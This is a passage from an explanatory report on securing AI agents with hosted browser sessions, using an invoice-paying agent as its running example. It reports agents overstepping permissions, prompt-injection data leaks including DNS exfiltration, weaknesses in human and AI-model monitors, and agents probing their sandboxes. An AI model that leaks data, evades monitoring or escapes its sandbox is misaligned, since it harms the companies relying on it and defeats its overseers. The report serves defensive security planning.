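In four of the seven cases, the vendor at first rejected the report, closed it or declined to fix the problem. A company that follows only its vendors' security notices could therefore miss flaws that affect it.

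### Whether a person watching is a safeguard

The employee in the invoice case watches the agent through a live view and can stop it. The best available evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from a different setup, the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

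Most prompts concern harmless commands that even a careful user would approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

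Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model reviews each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But its figures on ordinary use suggest that many developers don't want to review every step either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

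Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It could easily make the same mistake with an invoice agent, by treating a request to pay a supplier as permission to pay whatever account the invoice names. Anthropic still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems.

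People may do better when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference is probably that a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to improve it. Still, the difference is a reason to ask an employee to approve each payment once, with the supplier and amount in view, rather than every click leading up to it. But an employee who approves a hundred payments a day may still end up like the testers who had seen 50 prompts.

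Unlike a permission prompt, a live view doesn't make the agent wait for the employee. If the employee looks away, the agent carries on and may submit the payment. Even an attentive employee may have only a second or two to stop it after the account number appears and before the agent presses the button.

Watching does let the employee see how the agent's actions fit together. An agent that leaves the payment form to write a message on the supplier's portal might look suspicious, even if each click would seem harmless in a separate prompt. Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise this way. Anthropic found that they auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. However, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest stretches of independent work exceed 40 minutes, and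 few people would watch a screen closely for that long.

Anthropic didn't measure people watching a live view, so neither the 93% nor the 13.6% applies to them directly. They would probably notice an agent drifting from a long task more often than they would stop a single quick mistake. The reported leaks would also have been hard to see. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had to expand a collapsed line in the conversation to find the upload command. In Radware's test, the screen showed no sign of the leak, and DNS lookups don't appear in a picture of a browser. A company shouldn't rely on a live view as its main protection for payments, because a hold in the accounting system works whether or not anyone is watching.

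### What incident reports leave out

These reports cover a few systems that don't represent the rest. Researchers tend to study well-known products, and a successful attack makes a better article than a failed one. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Vendors also decide how much to reveal. Simon Willison, who praised Anthropic's account, complained in his post about Anthropic that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation. Many of the cases here involve Claude partly because Anthropic has written openly about its failures, and they don't show that Claude leaks more data than its competitors.

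Public incident databases don't correct for this, so counting their entries would mix thefts with demonstrations. The OECD runs a monitor that collects and classifies news reports about AI. Its entry *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) records the AgentCore research as a security breach that had happened, although the researchers were attacking systems they had set up themselves. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), also from the OECD, describes Radware's very similar demonstration as something that could have led to harm. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) reports that Anthropic addressed the flaw on the Mac, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic issued no direct fix.

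The reports also don't show how many sessions ran, how many of them attackers targeted, or how many lost data, so a company can't use them to estimate how often hosted sessions fail. The phishing exercise has a known number of runs, but all 25 used the same prompt. The 500,000 people in the Mac case were users of the software, not victims. None of the disclosures described here identifies a customer who lost data, but a customer may find no trace of a leak from a provider's servers. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 reported the same gap in AWS's sandbox within eleven weeks of each other, so a criminal could probably have found it too, though neither report can establish whether one did.

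## What adoption, cost and official guidance show

Purchasing records show whether organisations that tried remote browsing kept paying for it. Most of these records concern people reading webpages, because hosted browsers for AI agents are too new to have a comparable history.

### Early buyers and a forecast

Some of the first large users were US nuclear weapons laboratories. Around 2009, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia began browsing the web on virtual desktops that ran on servers and kept nothing after a session. The arrangement eventually served thousands of federal employees. Security staff had long kept critical networks physically apart from the internet, and the disposable desktops applied the same idea to web browsing. But weapons laboratories have unusually capable enemies, so their willingness to accept the cost is little evidence that an ordinary company would accept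 it.

In 2017 the research firm Gartner forecast that more than half of enterprises would actively begin to isolate their browsing within three years. It's hard to say whether that happened, partly because even a company that isolated only the links in suspicious emails would count as having begun.

Gartner (2025) later forecast that 25% of organisations would use a secure enterprise browser by 2028. This rival design runs on the employee's own device under the company's rules. The two forecasts cover different products, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the first was wrong, though Gartner may have grown more cautious about how quickly companies change their browsers.

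### The Pentagon's contract

The Pentagon's programme is much better documented. In June 2018 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, asked suppliers about moving web browsing from staff computers to servers outside its network. It wanted enough licences for about 60% of 3.1 million users to browse at once, or nearly 1.9 million sessions.

DISA tested two prototypes before the main award, according to *By Light to Support DISA's Cloud Based Internet Isolation Program* (Edwards, 2020). In August 2020, it chose By Light, an IT contractor, for an agreement worth up to $198.9 million over as many as five years. DISA said the service would handle browsing that wasn't essential to a mission.

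DISA continued the programme on 11 May 2026 by awarding By Light a new contract worth $298.1 million to supply Menlo Security's Cloud Browser, according to a copy of the award notice on the contracting site FedOps. The notice describes Cloud Browser as the department's primary remote browser isolation service, "supporting approximately 3.2 million users". That is probably the number of people the service covers, which may be well above the number who use it on a given day.

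The new contract comes to about $93 per user, or $19 a year if it also lasts five years. A company with 500 employees is unlikely to get that price. The total is one and a half times the 2020 ceiling, but isolation itself may not have become more expensive, because DISA's request for bids included new licences and an additional AI feature for detecting threats, according to a summary on the procurement site Sweetspot.

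The renewal is good evidence that remote browsing can work at very large scale and that a large buyer will keep paying for it, but weaker evidence that DISA compared it with the alternatives. DISA asked for Menlo's product by name and planned to accept the cheapest adequate offer, so resellers were competing to supply the same technology. Moving millions of users to another service would have been expensive even if DISA had preferred one.

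A DISA request for information, copied on the tender site BidNet Direct, lists lower bandwidth use as an aim alongside security. A buyer might renew to reduce bandwidth use even if the security benefit turned out to be small.

None of these records shows that the Pentagon had fewer breaches. To find out, DISA would have to compare similar offices with and without isolation, or count infections before and after introducing it while keeping its other defences the same. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz reports that DISA announced the isolation award together with a $493.9 million contract with By Light for inspecting network traffic. With both in place, it would be hard to tell which one caused a fall in infections.

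The Pentagon's use also differs from the invoice case because its staff can read public websites in a session that holds nothing valuable, while an invoice agent's session is logged in to the accounting system.

### What it costs to run and to use

Every hosted session needs a browser running on a server, and a full browser uses a lot of memory. Cloudflare released Kitesurf in August 2026 partly to reduce that memory use for agents. It leaves out features that only people need, such as tabs and extensions. The figures below come from Cloudflare's own tests, which compared Kitesurf with Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is built on. They are medians of five runs on 14 web addresses, and Chromium was already running when each test began.

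| Cloudflare's measurement | Kitesurf | Chromium |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, screenshot | 380 ms | 1,173 ms |
| Processor time, extracting HTML | 229 ms | 877 ms |
| Memory, screenshot | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB |
| Memory, extracting HTML | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB |
| Time to finish, screenshot | 1,148 ms | 637 ms |
| Time to finish, extracting HTML | 820 ms | 472 ms |

Kitesurf used between a fifth and a seventh of the memory Chromium did but took nearly twice as long. If a provider charges for memory by the second, the longer running time reduces Kitesurf's advantage from 4.7 times to 2.6 times for a screenshot, and from 7 times to 4 times for HTML. But this calculation leaves out the memory used to keep Chromium ready between tasks.

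*Cloudflare Launches Kitesurf, a Lightweight Browser Built for AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) advises companies to consider the limits of the beta version. According to Cloudflare's *Kitesurf* documentation, the browser can't play video, pass some of the checks that websites use to block bots, or keep a long session logged in. It displays "much of" Cloudflare's own dashboard, but not all of it. The invoice agent might be able to use Kitesurf to read a supplier's public webpage, but it would probably need Chromium for the accounting system.

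Some of the saving comes from lighter isolation. Cloudflare's *Introducing Kitesurf* (2026) describes a browser that runs in V8 isolates, which are compartments with their own memory inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Many isolates can share one process, so their separation depends first on V8's code, whereas a microVM relies on the processor's hardware. Cloudflare can put other defences around the isolates, but a company choosing on price should ask what they are.

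Streaming also makes employees wait, because each click has to travel to the data centre and the new picture has to travel back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each response, before the time needed to draw, compress and display the picture. People notice such delays most when they type or scroll. An agent's browser can run next to its software in the data centre, so only the person watching has to wait for the stream, though the delay leaves that person less time to stop a payment.

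Whether streaming saves bandwidth depends on what people do. The remote browser downloads the page, with its advertisements and scripts, and the employee's connection carries only the picture. According to figures in Microsoft's remote desktop guide, ten minutes of editing a document uses 7.5 to 22.5 megabytes, more than it takes to load many webpages. A still page uses almost no data after the first picture, while full-screen video uses 2.5 to 8.5 megabits per second, roughly what a video site would send directly. An office where people mostly read will therefore save more than one where they watch training videos.

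Pixel streaming can also shut out employees who use screen readers. These programs turn a page into speech or braille using the accessibility tree, a description of the page that the local browser supplies. A video has no such description, so a local screen reader may be able to read little except the viewer's own buttons. The provider could run a screen reader inside the session and stream the sound, but that wouldn't operate a braille display on the employee's desk. It could also send the accessibility tree with the picture, but the laptop would then process more data from the session. DOM reconstruction avoids much of the problem because the local browser still receives the page's structure.

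Before signing a contract, a company should have employees who use screen readers try the service with the company's real applications. In the invoice case, a separate approval page that shows the supplier and the amount as ordinary text would help these employees and also guard against a falsified picture.

### Hosted sessions or a managed local browser

Suppliers of hosted sessions argue that a company can control agents better centrally. Microsoft's *Why Cloud Browsers Are Becoming Enterprise Infrastructure for AI Agents and Automation*, published in August 2026, presents managed cloud browsers as a way to run many sessions with security, governance and monitoring. Microsoft makes a similar case for its cloud desktops for agents, where a company can apply the identity and security systems it already uses for employees. Amazon's AgentCore offers similar central control through permissions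 and recordings.

Browserbase, which sells cloud browsers, argues in *Why AI agents need a cloud browser (not a local one)* that a local browser runs on one machine with one person watching it, while agents often work unattended and in large numbers. An agent that processes invoices overnight can't depend on an employee's laptop staying open.

The other camp wants to enforce the company's rules in a managed browser on the employee's device. Island, one of its best-known suppliers, argues against streaming pixels, although it also sells remote isolation for selected cases. In *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, Leland (2026), an Island executive, writes that security teams struggle to know which AI tools their staff use. A managed browser can help them find out because employees reach most of those tools through it. It can restrict copying and uploading much as a hosted session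 does, but without the delay, and local screen readers keep working. No additional firm has to decrypt the page.

Its weakness is that the page's code still runs on the laptop, where a serious browser flaw or a malicious extension can do damage. In *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026), a security chief at the consultancy GuidePoint describes plug-ins and malicious code running in browsers as a growing route of attack. *Prisma Browser*, which promotes Palo Alto Networks' own managed browser, mentions a Chrome flaw the company found that let an extension hijack the panel for Google's Gemini AI.

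A company that mainly fears hostile webpages has good reason to prefer a hosted session, at least for sites it doesn't trust. If it mainly worries about staff pasting customer lists into a chatbot, a managed local browser may do the job for less money and annoyance. Neither design stops an agent from acting on a false note about bank details. Many companies could sensibly use both. Microsoft sells both, and its *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announces a limited preview of agents in its managed browser.

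Product documentation can be more cautious than marketing. Microsoft's *Browser automation* describes a tool that gives agents isolated browser sessions in the cloud, and tells customers to use it on machines with "no access to sensitive data or critical resources". A company that followed this advice could have the agent look up a supplier's address, but not enter a payment.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

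In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers for now. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the report, which Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote about products such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their reasons, which include prompt injection, mistaken actions, passwords lost to phishing sites and expensive wrong purchases. They also worried that employees would use the browser to complete their security training.

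Moving the browser to the cloud would resolve few of these objections. An allowlist could keep an agent away from most phishing sites, and an account with a low spending limit would limit the loss from a wrong purchase. But the agent could still misread a page or follow an injected instruction, and a hosted agent can click through a training course as easily as a local one.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because employees already use these tools throughout their companies. Palo Alto Networks argues more narrowly that a company can block Comet or Atlas fairly easily but would struggle to block Chrome, which now has its own AI features. Palo Alto Networks profits if companies buy a managed browser instead, but its point is sound. A company can still switch off agent features in the browsers it manages, and a temporary ban may well be right for staff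 with access to payments. A ban won't cover employees' personal phones, so the company also needs to offer a permitted tool that is good enough to use.

### What security agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems.

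One of its hypothetical examples resembles the invoice case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when installing it. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent's account. The logs look normal because a trusted account made every request.

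The agencies recommend isolating agents to limit the damage from such a failure, and separating high-risk agents from the rest. They also say an agent should not be able to write to its own logs. A recorder that runs inside the agent's browser, like AgentCore's, fits that advice poorly. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend a person's approval in addition to agreement between several agents.

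The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it recommends sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with network access denied by default. Necessary connections should go through an allowlist or a "service-aware" proxy, which checks the service being used as well as its address. Such a proxy could have caught the leaks through Anthropic's approved address if it had also checked whose account each request used.

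The NCSC also advises separating the place where the agent acts from the server that runs the model, which most hosted sessions already do. It says the damage an agent could cause depends partly on the logged-in sessions, keys and passwords available to it, which would include a saved browser profile for the accounting system. The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its sandbox, and wants organisations to be able to cut its connections to the network and the model at once. That would stop further payments but wouldn't reverse any the agent had already submitted.

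This advice supports isolating agents but doesn't require streaming the screen. A well-configured sandbox on a company's own server could satisfy most of it, but a hosted session with open network access and a login that grants broad access would not. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace its interim advice.

The joint guidance also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If a supplier can send invoices as structured data, ordinary software can match the amount to a purchase order and take the bank details from the company's own register. No model then has to read those invoices, and the agent is needed only for suppliers who still send PDFs.
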